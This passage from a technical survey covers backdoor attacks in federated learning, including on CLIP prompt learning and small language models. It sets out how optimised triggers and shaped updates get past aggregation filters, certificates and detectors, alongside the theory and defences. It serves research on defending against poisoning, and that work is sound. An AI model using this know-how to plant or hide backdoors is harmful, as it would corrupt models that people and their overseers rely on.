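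None of these backdoors lasted by the 50% threshold that Dao and colleagues use, because all 20 combinations of attack, rule and setting fell below it within the first 20 rounds after the attack. An unattacked detector also misses some incidents in the dark, so part of the remaining 20% to 25% may be ordinary error. The honest agencies probably also had correctly labelled low-light footage of incidents, and training on it would work against the backdoor. Honest clients have no correctly labelled examples that contain an optimised pixel pattern, so backdoors that use one may fade more slowly.

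### Cameras and lighting

If a model takes its images from a camera, an attacker can use an optimised pixel pattern only by printing it or attaching it to something, and the pattern must still work after the camera has recorded it. A trigger such as darkness can occur without the attacker's help. Attackers who upload image files can add the pattern to the files directly.

According to *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), attacks in the physical world have to survive changes in lighting, pose and distance, and are often more conspicuous as a result. *BadDepth* (2025), which attacks models that estimate distance from a single image, had to adjust its trigger repeatedly because cameras record printed colours differently. *FIGhost* (2025) marks traffic signs with fluorescent ink and trains the model on the mark's appearance under many conditions. None of the three attacks involves federated learning.

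Small shifts in position can also weaken a trigger. In the linear classifier used earlier to explain universal perturbations, a pattern that changes every colour value slightly in the right direction moves the score by 0.92. If the camera moves slightly and the pattern lands one pixel to the side, each change is multiplied by a neighbouring weight instead. If the signs of neighbouring weights are unrelated, the effect on the score typically falls to about 0.017, no more than random noise would cause. Image networks tolerate small movements much better than this classifier, so the effect would shrink less. Still, DPOT chooses exact pixel positions, and IBA's final patterns change each pixel by at most 0.05, so both attacks are likely to become less effective.

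Poisoning could help an attacker who needs a physical trigger, because it can teach the model to respond to many versions of that trigger. Such an attacker may therefore gain more from compromised clients than one who can edit image files. Testing this would require photographs of printed triggers and models trained with and without poisoning.

Everyday objects are easier to put in front of a camera. *Color Matters* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) used face masks and sunglasses as triggers for a model that classifies hair colour, varying only the object's colour. Two of the ten clients were malicious. In one set of runs, the server had no defence and the attackers trained in the ordinary way. In the other, the server used Multi-Krum and the attackers used SABLE's training loss. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent when the object's colour matched the target hair colour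 (white for blond, black for black) and when it did not.

| Object and target | No defence, matching | No defence, other colour | Multi-Krum, matching | Multi-Krum, other colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, blond | 91.7 | 84.7 | 86.1 | 71.8 |
| Sunglasses, blond | 94.1 | 87.9 | 96.9 | 90.1 |
| Mask, black | 99.9 | 91.3 | 99.8 | 95.5 |
| Sunglasses, black | 96.6 | 93.0 | 97.7 | 94.9 |

The matching colour did better in all eight comparisons, by 2.8 to 14.3 points. The largest gap is unreliable because the 71.8% result had a standard deviation of 35.5 points between runs. Choosing a colour is a simple way of optimising a trigger, and the gain fits the idea that a trigger works better if it resembles the target class. But a white mask might also make an unpoisoned model predict "blond" more often, in which case the gain would not come from the backdoor.

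Herath and colleagues added the masks and sunglasses with image-editing software, so they did not test how real ones would work in front of a camera. Their results still show that a trigger need not be a computed pattern to get past Multi-Krum, at least when a fifth of the clients are malicious and the attackers also shape their updates.

### When the parties hold different features of the same people

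In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different information about the same people. An insurer that wants to predict risk might work with a maker of fitness trackers and a health centre. Each partner runs its own network on its own data and sends the insurer an embedding for each person, which is a list of numbers that summarises that person's record. The insurer joins the embeddings and feeds them to a classifier, and it does not share the labels with its partners.

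Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, found that all earlier attacks on vertical federated learning require the attacker to identify some training examples of the target class. A partner would not have that knowledge, because the insurer has no duty to reveal the labels or even the model's predictions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that none of the existing attacks is feasible without it.

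Of the 11 attack variants that Zhao and colleagues compare, only two, BackSplitVFL and VILLAIN, constrain the trigger to make it harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues also found that attacks with nearly perfect reported success rates achieved almost nothing useful on realistic datasets.

These findings do not transfer directly to ordinary federated learning, because the server and the attacker have access to different information there. The insurer receives a separate embedding for every person, so a trigger's effect has to appear in a single sample. An ordinary federated server never sees the triggered inputs. It receives one update per client, which mixes the effects of hundreds of clean and poisoned examples. The ordinary attacker also has the labelled data and whole model it needs to search for a trigger with a low loss, while a malicious partner in the vertical setting has only its own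 part of the model.

The vertical setting has advantages for the attacker too. The partner takes part in every prediction, so it can insert the trigger into its embedding at any time, without needing a camera or valid pixel values. The insurer also cannot expel a suspect without rebuilding the classifier, which needs every partner's embedding.

### Prompt learning and language models

Most evidence on optimised triggers comes from image classifiers with a few million weights that the clients train in full. Larger models are often impractical to train this way. In federated prompt learning, the clients leave a large pretrained model unchanged and train only a prompt, here a short list of numerical vectors added to the model's text input, and send only that prompt to the server.

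In *SABRE-FL*, Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025) attacked prompt learning for CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. A quarter of the clients were malicious, and each of these learned its own faint noise pattern that moved an image's embedding towards the description of the target class. The table gives, in per cent, the accuracy on clean images without a defence and the share of triggered images assigned to the target class under each rule.

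| Images | Clean accuracy | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft types | 32.8 | 93.9 | 79.4 | 83.1 | 16.4 |
| Textures | 65.6 | 34.8 | 28.1 | 31.0 | 8.7 |
| Flowers | 77.9 | 41.7 | 10.4 | 12.3 | 3.8 |
| Food | 90.0 | 20.6 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Pets | 94.2 | 16.3 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 7.8 |

Except on aircraft, the attack was much weaker than A3FL or IBA were on CIFAR-10, even though it used more malicious clients. The model was least accurate at its ordinary task on aircraft, which may be why the attack worked best there, since a model that can barely tell aircraft types apart may need only a small push towards the target.

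FLAME also worked far better here than in BackFed, where A3FL reached 99.6% against it on CIFAR-10, possibly because the clients here train so few parameters. CLIP's image encoder is frozen and cannot learn to recognise the trigger, so the whole backdoor has to fit into the prompt, where it may be easier to detect.

The FLAME results also suggest that this attack depended on its poisoned updates, unlike DPOT on CIFAR-10. If the triggers had mainly exploited a weakness CLIP already had, filtering updates would not have stopped them, yet under FLAME they worked on only 3% to 16% of images. However, each attacker fitted its trigger together with its own prompt, and a trigger fitted to the final global prompt might have done better.

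Dao and colleagues tested two small language models, one that predicts the next word in Reddit comments and one that classifies the sentiment of short messages. The triggers were fixed phrases. The attackers controlled 10% of the clients, poisoned all of those clients' data and scaled their updates. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 95% during the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards. The sentiment classifier's clean accuracy fell by more than three points when the attack began, which an operator might have noticed, and then recovered.

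The experiment shows that backdoors in small language models can last, but it provides little evidence that optimising the trigger helps. Clipping works best against scaled updates, and a fixed phrase that already succeeds more than 95% of the time leaves almost no room for improvement. The search for a better trigger is also more limited in text than in images, because an attacker has to replace whole words and can't adjust them slightly like pixel values.

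## What theory says about how much an attacker can hide

The attacks described so far got past particular aggregation rules under particular conditions, so a better rule might still stop them. Theorists have shown that no rule can fully protect training when honest clients' data differ, but also that there are limits on what attackers can achieve. Most of these theorems concern the model's overall loss or the size of errors in its weights, and a backdoor can succeed while both look normal.

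### An odd client or a malicious one

Suppose ten clients train a model with a single weight, and each client's loss is half the squared distance from the value it prefers. Nine clients prefer 0 and the tenth prefers 10. If the tenth client is honest, the best shared weight is the average, 1. If it is malicious, the best weight is 0. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it must choose the same weight. The safest choice is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 either way.

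Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved a general version of this argument. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of clients that may be malicious, and let $\zeta^2$ bound the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the mean honest gradient. For any training algorithm, there are clients for which the final model satisfies

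$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f(w) \rVert^2 \;\ge\; c\,\delta\,\zeta^2 ,$$

where $f$ is the honest clients' average loss and $c$ is a constant. The gradient $\nabla f$ would be zero at the best model. In the example, $\delta$ is 0.1, $\zeta^2$ is 9 (when all ten clients are honest) and the remaining squared gradient is 0.25. Doubling the malicious share doubles the bound, and doubling the typical disagreement between honest clients quadruples it. Longer training doesn't help, because the server lacks the information to tell the two cases apart.

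Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) saw this confusion in an experiment in *Attack of the Tails*. Their attacker labelled photos of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, while ten honest clients held similar photos with the correct label. Krum never selected an update from any client with such photos, honest or malicious. Multi-Krum accepted some, but only when several of those ten honest clients took part in the same round.

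An attacker can hide perfectly by copying an honest client. In the "mimic" attack by Karimireddy and colleagues, every malicious client sends the same update as one honest client, so no filter can tell them apart. With 5 of 25 clients malicious and each honest client holding only some of the handwritten digits, accuracy was 92.7% with plain averaging, 78.9% with the geometric median (RFA), 64.3% with the coordinate-wise median and 37.3% with Krum. But the attack can only give one honest client too much influence, and it cannot plant a backdoor because the copied update contains no trigger.

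### How close existing rules come to the limit

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure a rule by how far its result can lie from the honest average. With $f$ malicious clients among $n$, a rule $F$ has robustness coefficient $\kappa$ if, for every set $S$ of $n-f$ updates,

$$\Big\lVert F(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n) - \bar\Delta_S \Big\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} \lVert \Delta_i - \bar\Delta_S \rVert^2 ,$$

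where $\bar\Delta_S$ is the average of the updates in $S$. The server doesn't know which clients are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every possible set. A smaller $\kappa$ is better, and no rule can have one below $f/(n-2f)$. The table applies their formulas to 50 clients. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures show how the guarantees change with the number of attackers, not exact errors.

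| Rule | 2 malicious | 10 malicious | 20 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.04 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.05 | 0.44 | 6.00 |
| Krum | 1.04 | 1.33 | 3.00 |
| Median, geometric median | 1.09 | 1.78 | 9.00 |

With few attackers, only the trimmed mean comes close to the limit. The other rules can miss the honest average even when nobody attacks. If nearly half of the clients send +1 and the rest send −1, the average is about 0, but Krum and both medians return +1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on uneven data with no attackers and got 98.8% accuracy with averaging, 89.9% with Krum, 82.6% with RFA and 80.4% with the median. They attribute the lower accuracy to models that learned only the two or three most common digits.

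Both papers repair these rules by averaging some updates before applying them. In bucketing, the server puts clients into small random groups and passes each group's average to the rule. With two clients per group, the variance among honest inputs halves, but the share of inputs that contain a malicious update can double. Under the mimic attack, bucketing raised accuracy from 37.3% to 53.2% with Krum and from 78.9% to 91.2% with RFA. Allouah and colleagues instead replace each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours, including itself. They proved that this step gives Krum and both medians the best possible dependence on the malicious share, up to a constant.

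### Why a small error can still contain a backdoor

None of these bounds limits the attack success rate (ASR). Karimireddy and colleagues say they study the model's overall accuracy, not its performance on a subproblem such as a backdoor. The trimmed mean has almost the best possible coefficient when attackers are few, and Krum has a much worse one. Yet on CIFAR-10 in BackFed, the trimmed mean did nothing to stop A3FL, while Krum resisted it fairly well.

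The two-weight model used earlier to explain DPOT shows how this can happen. The clean input is $(1, 0)$ and its correct output is 1, so honest clients' loss depends only on the first weight. Suppose training has brought this weight to 1. The second weight can take any value without affecting the honest loss or its gradient. If a trigger sets the second coordinate to 1, a model with a second weight of 1 outputs 2, while a model with a second weight of −2 outputs −1, the attacker's target. Both models are perfect by the measure used in the theorems, although the second has the backdoor.

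This also limits the one exception to the lower bound that Karimireddy and colleagues found. If the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, the honest clients' gradients all shrink to zero. As these gradients become more alike, attempts to derail training stand out, and a suitable aggregation rule can reach an exact optimum despite the attackers. But a model with that much spare capacity may have many optima, some of them with backdoors. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, smaller networks were harder to backdoor than wider ones but did worse on the main task.

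### How far a value can stray and still be the median

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, worked out how much room the spread of honest updates gives an attacker. They treat each weight separately and assume that honest clients' values follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. All $m$ malicious clients send the same value, $\mu + z\sigma$. To make it the median, the attacker needs a majority of the $n$ values at or above it. That takes $s = \lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1 - m$ honest clients whose values happen to lie even further out. There are $n-m$ honest clients, so the largest workable $z$ satisfies

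$$\Phi(z) = \frac{n-m-s}{n-m},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) gives the formula in this form. The first preprint by Baruch and colleagues has $(n-s)/n$ on the right-hand side. This counts the malicious clients as if they too were random draws, and it overstates the room: 0.58 standard deviations for 12 malicious clients out of 50, compared with 0.34 from the later formula. The table uses the later formula with 50 clients.

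| Malicious clients | Honest clients needed further out | Room in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 of 48 | 0 |
| 5 | 21 of 45 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 14 of 38 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 6 of 30 | 0.84 |
| 24 | 2 of 26 | 1.43 |

With 2 malicious clients, half of the honest clients would need values beyond the malicious one, so the attacker could only submit the honest median, which would gain it nothing.

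An attacker with 2 of 50 clients can still shift the median slightly by sending extreme values. If both malicious values lie above all 48 honest ones, the median moves up by one position in the ranking. Near the middle of 48 normally distributed values, neighbours are about 0.05 standard deviations apart, so the shift is too small to notice in one round. It can build up over hundreds of rounds, though, in weights that honest clients don't correct. This is consistent with the earlier CIFAR-10 tests, in which 2 of 50 clients could backdoor a server that used the median, provided their fixed trigger was large.

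The calculation shows why a small group of attackers needs a different approach. Baruch and colleagues looked for a backdoor within the permitted range and planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 models with 20% of clients corrupted. An attacker with 4% of clients has no such range, but it can choose a trigger that requires little change to the model, as DPOT does. Baruch and colleagues' attack also requires the attacker to set weights directly.

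A server can also look for small shifts that persist over time. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) presents an algorithm that uses past gradients to filter clients. It recovered full accuracy against this kind of attack, even with 24 of 50 clients malicious. The test did not cover backdoors, and the method comes from work that assumes all clients have similar data. When their data differ, an honest client's updates can also deviate in the same direction for many rounds.

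### From adversarial examples to backdoors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that an unpoisoned model misclassifies it. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang and colleagues proved that if adversarial examples exist, a small change to the weights can plant a backdoor. They consider a set $D$ of ordinary inputs and a set $D_{\text{edge}}$ of rare inputs that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. Suppose that changing each rare input by less than $\varepsilon$ would already produce the attacker's label. Then some change to a single layer's weights gives the unaltered rare inputs that label and leaves the model's answers on $D$ as they were. The size of the change is at most

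$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures how distinct all these inputs look to that layer.

In the proof, the new weights must make the layer respond to each unaltered rare input as it previously responded to the altered version, without changing its responses to ordinary inputs. These conditions are linear equations in the weights, and they have a solution if the layer has enough inputs. The weights need to change less when the rare inputs are less like the ordinary ones. For example, take a linear model with weights $(1, 1)$, an ordinary input $(1, 0)$ and a rare input $(0, 1)$, both with output 1. The attacker can bring the rare input's output to −1 by lowering the second weight by 2, which doesn't affect the ordinary input's output. If the rare input is $(1, 0.1)$ instead, the second weight has to fall by 21.

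The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The network must be fully connected, no layer may amplify its input, and the attacked layer must have at least as many inputs as there are examples in the two sets together. The last layer of the network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 512 inputs, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist. A client that trains on poisoned data might not find them, and the server might not accept the update.

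Still, the bound helps to explain optimised triggers if triggered images replace the rare inputs. Then $\varepsilon$ is the further change a triggered image needs before the current model gives it the target label. The better the trigger already works, the smaller the weight change the attacker needs. Lyu and colleagues' lower bound for CerP shrinks to zero in the same way.

Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. Their conclusion applies to a defender who wants to rule out every backdoored model close to the current one. An aggregation rule only has to keep the attacker from reaching such a model, which is easier.

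### How hard it is to find a backdoor

Wang and colleagues also proved that detecting backdoors is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method works in all cases unless P = NP. Their defender has a network and a function that gives the correct answer for every input, and must decide whether the two ever differ. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. It translates the formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere unless such a combination exists. Deciding whether this network ever differs from one that always outputs zero therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

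The result applies to the hardest networks anyone could construct, which may look nothing like an image classifier with a trigger. It also counts any difference from the correct answer as a backdoor, including ordinary mistakes. A practical detector has an easier problem because it can look for a pattern that works on many images.

Another proposition concerns detection by gradient search, in which the defender starts from some input and follows the model's gradients towards a suspicious one. Wang and colleagues describe two functions that are both zero, with zero gradients, except in a region that is meant to be so small that a random starting point would almost never hit it. Their published example mistakenly defines this region as the inputs whose coordinates average at least ½, which make up half of all possible inputs. Raising the threshold to ¾ repairs the argument, because the region's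 share is then at most $e^{-n/8}$ for inputs with $n$ coordinates.

DPOT and A3FL attackers cannot use this kind of concealment. They find the trigger by following the model's gradients, so a defender with the same model and some images can run the same search. The search may also find a natural backdoor that nobody planted.

### What data poisoning can achieve

DPOT's attacker can change only training data. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain conditions, poisoning data is as powerful as sending arbitrary updates. In their setting, each client has a personal model, which training pulls towards a shared model. If an attacker can steer the shared model to a given target by sending freely chosen gradients that converge, then it can also bring the model as close to that target as it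 wants by poisoning data, and the reverse also holds.

The attacker works out which personal model would pull the shared model to the target, fabricates a large dataset whose labels come from that personal model, and trains honestly on it. The proof assumes that losses are convex and that a client with enough consistent data always ends up with the model its data describe, whatever the other clients do. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that linear and logistic regression can meet this second condition. Under these assumptions, the impossibility results for differing clients also apply to data poisoning, so hardware that enforces honest training would not remove them.

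The equivalence covers only the final result of training. It does not guarantee that the poisoned client's updates look normal during training, or that the dataset is small. But poisoned data are easier to justify than a forged gradient because, as Farhadkhani and colleagues point out, the client can disclose its whole dataset and prove that it did every computation correctly.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested how far the idea carries over to neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Their attacker knows the current weights and the aggregation rule, computes a harmful gradient, and then searches for images whose gradient matches it as closely as possible. Poisoning as little as 1% of the data could reduce an image classifier's accuracy to chance. Overall, poisoned data did less damage than freely chosen gradients,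 but the worst outcomes were equally severe.

Poisoning data is weaker than choosing gradients directly because most of the gradients an attacker might want do not correspond to any image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a BackFed client with 500 images could adjust about 1.5 million numbers, while the classifier has about 11 million weights. Bouaziz and colleagues tried only to ruin the model's accuracy. A backdoor attacker has a narrower aim and does not need to match one particular gradient, so their results do not settle how much being restricted to poisoned data limits a backdoor.

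### What a certificate covers

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the model's prediction on a given input. Two of these defences apply to federated backdoors.

In CRFL (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the server clips the global model and adds noise to its weights in each round. To classify an input, it takes a vote across many noisy copies of the final model. CRFL certifies that the vote on an input is the same as it would have been after clean training, as long as the backdoor's total size is below a limit. That size depends on how much the attackers alter their training examples, how many examples and clients they use, and how strongly they scale their updates.

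FLCert (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) assumes a limit only on the number of malicious clients. In one version, the server divides the clients into separate groups, trains a model for each group and lets the models vote. Each malicious client belongs to one group, so $m$ of them can change at most $m$ votes. If the winning label leads by more than $2m$ votes, the malicious clients cannot change the result, whatever updates they send.

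Suppose that 50 clients form ten groups, each of which trains one model, and that two clients are malicious. On a clean photo of a dog, nine models trained without poisoning vote "dog" and one votes "bird". The two malicious clients can reduce this lead of eight by at most four, so they can't change the answer. If the attacker adds an optimised trigger to the photo, eight of the ten unpoisoned models vote "bird". The lead is then six, so the certificate also holds for this input, but it guarantees the wrong answer, "bird".

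The certificate compares poisoned training with clean training on the same input, not the triggered photo with the clean one. It therefore protects against a fixed patch that has little effect on unpoisoned models, because they would still vote "dog" by a wide margin, but it cannot protect against a trigger that already makes them misclassify the photo.

Zhang and colleagues report that DPOT reached an ASR of 99.2% against FLCert. This result alone does not refute the certificate, because the groups' models may have misclassified many of the triggered images even without poisoning, as in DPOT's control experiment. On other images, the trigger may have split the vote so evenly that the certificate gave no guarantee, and a few poisoned groups could change the result. For instance, if the trigger alone makes five of ten models vote for the attacker's label, one more vote gives that label a majority.

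An attack would contradict the proof only if $m$ malicious clients changed the label of a triggered image when that label led by more than $2m$ votes among models trained without poisoning. Such a result would point to an error in the proof or the software. To look for one, an experimenter would have to run the same triggered images through the unpoisoned models and count the votes.

### Is there a trade-off between stealth and success?

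No theorem appears to state how much ASR an attacker with an optimised trigger must give up to reach a given level of update stealth. DPOT's propositions link low loss to similar gradients in linear regression, but they do not cover whether the attack succeeds after aggregation. The subtitle of *Hammer and Anvil*, by Fenaux and colleagues, describes the work only as a step "toward" a theory of federated backdoors.

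There cannot be a general trade-off between how well an attacker hides and how often the attack succeeds. If a trigger fools every unpoisoned model, the attacker can send honest updates and still succeed every time. A theorem would have to limit how much poisoning raises the success rate above what the trigger achieves on an unpoisoned model.

For simple models, such a limit is easy to derive. Take a linear model, plain averaging of all $n$ clients in every round, and a convex loss with small training steps. Under these conditions, honest training never moves two models further apart. Suppose that each of $m$ malicious clients sends an update at most a distance $d$ from the one it would have sent honestly. After $T$ rounds, the poisoned model $w$ and the model $w'$ from clean training differ by at most $Tmd/n$. On a triggered input no longer than $R$, their outputs therefore differ by at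 most

$$\big|\varphi(x)^{\top} w - \varphi(x)^{\top} w'\big| \;\le\; R\,T\,\frac{m}{n}\,d .$$

With 2 malicious clients out of 50, a distance $d$ of 0.1 and 100 rounds, the limit is $0.4R$. The attack can succeed only on inputs for which the trigger brings the unpoisoned model within that limit of the target label. Hiding the updates better makes $d$ smaller, which lowers the limit, so the trigger has to bring the unpoisoned model closer to the target label. More rounds raise the limit, which is why small deviations can add up to a backdoor.

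Both steps of this argument fail for deep networks. Honest training can make two similar networks diverge, and a small change in the weights can greatly change the output. A bound that allows for the worst case in both steps would be too loose to rule out any realistic attack.

The clearest evidence of a trade-off between effectiveness and stealth in practice comes from vertical federated learning, where Zhao and colleagues scored how unusual each embedding looked and found that the more effective attacks were easier to detect. For effective attacks, the area under the ROC curve could come close to 1.0, so a malicious embedding almost always looked more unusual than a clean one. A version of the score that needs no labels ranked the attacks nearly the same way, with a correlation of up to 0.98. The stealthier attacks often failed. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether future attacks could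 achieve a much better balance.

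## Defences that do more than compare updates

Besides comparing updates with one another, a server can repair the global model, plant a test in it before sending it out, or have honest clients train it against suspicious patterns. A defence against optimised triggers has to deal with both the poisoned updates and the success a trigger already has on an unpoisoned model, but most defences address only the updates.

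### Hammer and Anvil

Fenaux and colleagues describe a backdoor attack by one number, the expected distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one:

$$\delta = \Big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{n-m}\sum_{k\ \text{honest}} \Delta_k\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{m}\sum_{k\ \text{malicious}} \Delta_k\Big] \Big\rVert ,$$

where $m$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. Filters and robust aggregation rules, the "anvil", work best when $\delta$ is large, because a distant update is easy to spot or to limit. The "hammer" is a repair step in which the server fine-tunes the aggregated model, training it further on a small set of clean examples. Fine-tuning works best when $\delta$ is small. Undoing a larger change takes more training, and the model then starts to lose what it learned from the clients.

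Suppose a filter stops every attack with $\delta$ above 3, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with $\delta$ below 2. An attack with a $\delta$ of 2.5 then survives both. A better filter that lowers the first threshold from 3 to 1.5 closes this gap. Adding a second filter to the first doesn't, and Fenaux and colleagues criticise FLAME's mix of clustering, clipping and noise for this reason.

They call their claims about large and small $\delta$ propositions, but they argue for them in words rather than deriving them from stated assumptions about the filter or the training. The claim that the two ranges can overlap is only a conjecture. It would be trivially true if accuracy did not matter, since the server could reset all the weights, so the interesting claim is that the ranges can overlap while the model stays useful.

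The proposition about filters has exceptions. On CIFAR-10 in BackFed, Krum stopped the unscaled fixed-trigger attack but not the scaled one, although scaling increases $\delta$. Krum is also more likely to select malicious updates when they lie close to one another, and $\delta$ does not measure that closeness.

### Tests with 20 clients

Fenaux and colleagues tested the conjecture against an attacker who knows the server's rule, sees every honest update before sending its own, and adjusts the malicious updates to stay just within what the defence accepts. They count a defence as broken when the attack success rate (ASR) exceeds 50%. The table shows how many of 20 clients the attacker needed on CIFAR-10, and the ASR and clean accuracy of the combined defence in per cent. They tried at most eight malicious clients.

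| Filter | Attackers needed, filter alone | Attackers needed, with fine-tuning | ASR, with fine-tuning | Accuracy, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5 | 79.6 |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9 | 83.5 |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7 | 79.1 |

Multi-Metrics scores updates by three distance measures and keeps the best 30%. Median of means splits the updates into random groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages. A single attacker defeated fine-tuning when it was used without a filter.

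The combinations with FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics also stayed unbroken with uneven CIFAR-10 data and on handwritten digits. ASR against them was between 12% and 38% across all three settings. They did not remove the backdoor completely, since the same combinations usually held ordinary fixed-trigger attacks to between 3% and 4%, even with eight malicious clients. Krum with fine-tuning did worse against model replacement, with an ASR of 21.7%. This result is also hard to reconcile with the proposition about filters, because model replacement sends the most distant updates.

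Fenaux and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal. With eight attackers and no defence, the model reached 84.6%, so the three unbroken combinations lowered accuracy by between 5 and 10 percentage points. Part of that drop comes from the filters, as the model reached about 80% with Krum or FLAME alone.

The repair step also needs 2,000 clean images, which is 4% of the training set and slightly fewer than the average client held. The server trains on them for up to 100 epochs and limits the size of each gradient, because without that limit the training often destroyed the model. A real server cannot measure the ASR to decide when to stop, but choosing the epoch with the best clean accuracy worked in every combination checked.

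### What fine-tuning leaves behind

None of the attacks in these experiments optimised its trigger. The adaptive attacker adjusted its updates, and the ordinary attacks used fixed patterns. This matters because, under the proposition about repair, the repaired model approaches one trained only on clean data as $\delta$ shrinks. That removes a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary patch, since a clean model ignores the patch, but even a clean model responds to an optimised trigger.

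In DPOT's control experiment, the trigger alone worked on more than half of the CIFAR-10 images under plain averaging, which would count as a broken defence by the 50% criterion. This shows that the ASR can be high even when $\delta$ is zero, a case that the framework does not cover. The result does not predict how the combined defences would perform, because the network and training differed from those in the Hammer and Anvil tests.

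Distance also doesn't fully predict whether fine-tuning can remove a backdoor. In the earlier two-weight model, a backdoor stored in the second weight survives any amount of fine-tuning on clean data, however small $\delta$ was in each round. The effect is less extreme in a real network, where clean images use most of the weights, but attacks such as CTO-VPA are designed to find parameters that further training preserves.

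The experiments assume that the attacker only needs to maximise distance. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on that filter combined with fine-tuning, because in both cases the attacker does best with the largest $\delta$ that gets past the filter. They therefore reused their attacks on the filters against the combined defences. An attacker who also chose the direction of its updates to survive fine-tuning might do better, and so might one who optimised the trigger.

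### Closer checks on direction

Other researchers have tried to improve the filter itself. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) proposes a filter called AlignIns that gives each update two scores. The first is the cosine similarity between the update and the current global model's weights. For the second, the server takes the 30% of coordinates where the update is largest and counts how many have the same sign as in most clients' updates. Using only large coordinates prevents millions of small, noisy ones from obscuring the few that matter.

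The server rejects an update if either score lies more than one standard deviation from the median, then clips the rest to their median length. If honest clients' scores were normally distributed, each check would reject about a third of them, and two independent checks would reject more than half. Accuracy without an attack was still 88.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.5% for plain averaging.

With 4 of 20 clients malicious and evenly distributed data, the mean ASR over three fixed-trigger attacks was 2.2%, compared with 61.7% under averaging. A perfect filter would have given 2.1%. With uneven data, one attack still reached an ASR of 47.0% with both checks but no clipping, and adding the clipping step reduced this to 1.7%. Much of the protection therefore came from limiting the updates that the checks had missed.

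AlignIns has a proven error bound. If fewer than a third of the clients are malicious and the server keeps enough updates, the squared distance between its result and the honest average is at most

$$\Big(1+\frac{m}{n-2m}\Big)\Big(\big(\tfrac{2}{\epsilon}+1\big)(2\bar\nu+\bar\zeta)+8c^2\Big),$$

where $\bar\nu$ measures the noise in honest gradients, $\bar\zeta$ the differences between honest clients, $c$ is the clipping length, and $\epsilon$ says how far the malicious share stays below a third. The term $8c^2$ alone allows an error almost three times as long as the longest update the server accepts. The bound thus owes more to clipping than to the direction checks, and like the bounds in the previous section it does not limit the ASR.

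AlignIns may fail against DPOT and PFedBA because it relies on malicious updates pointing in an unusual direction, which both attacks are designed to avoid. Fenaux and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack that they predict would defeat AlignIns, but they did not run it.

*FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a filter's sensitivity each round. When the updates are very similar, the server exaggerates their differences more, in case they include a stealthy attack. None of the three attacks used to test FAROS optimised a trigger. The results are also hard to rely on, because the ASR for one attack on CIFAR-10 is 4.67% in the text but 2.67% in the results table.

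### Planting a test in the model

BackdoorIndicator examines how each client's model behaves. Before sending out the global model, the server trains it to give chosen labels to out-of-distribution images, which do not belong to the task. Honest training tends to erase these associations. Training on a backdoor with the same target label tends to preserve them, because triggered images are also unlike normal members of the target class. The server then runs the same out-of-distribution images through each returned model and rejects a client if its model still predicts the chosen labels too accurately for any class.

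*Coward* (2025) objects that neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to an arbitrary class with high confidence. An honest client's model can therefore look as if it retained the planted labels, and planting them worsens this bias. The objection fits the BackFed results on FEMNIST, where BackdoorIndicator flagged nearly every honest update.

*TrojanDam* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports further weaknesses in BackdoorIndicator. The defence detects poorly early in training, and in one long attack the ASR reached 40% before detection became reliable. Malicious clients can also erase the planted task that detection relies on by training with a high learning rate. With uneven data, a fixed trigger reached an ASR of 80.4% this way. Dai and Li also designed BackdoorIndicator, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain these results.

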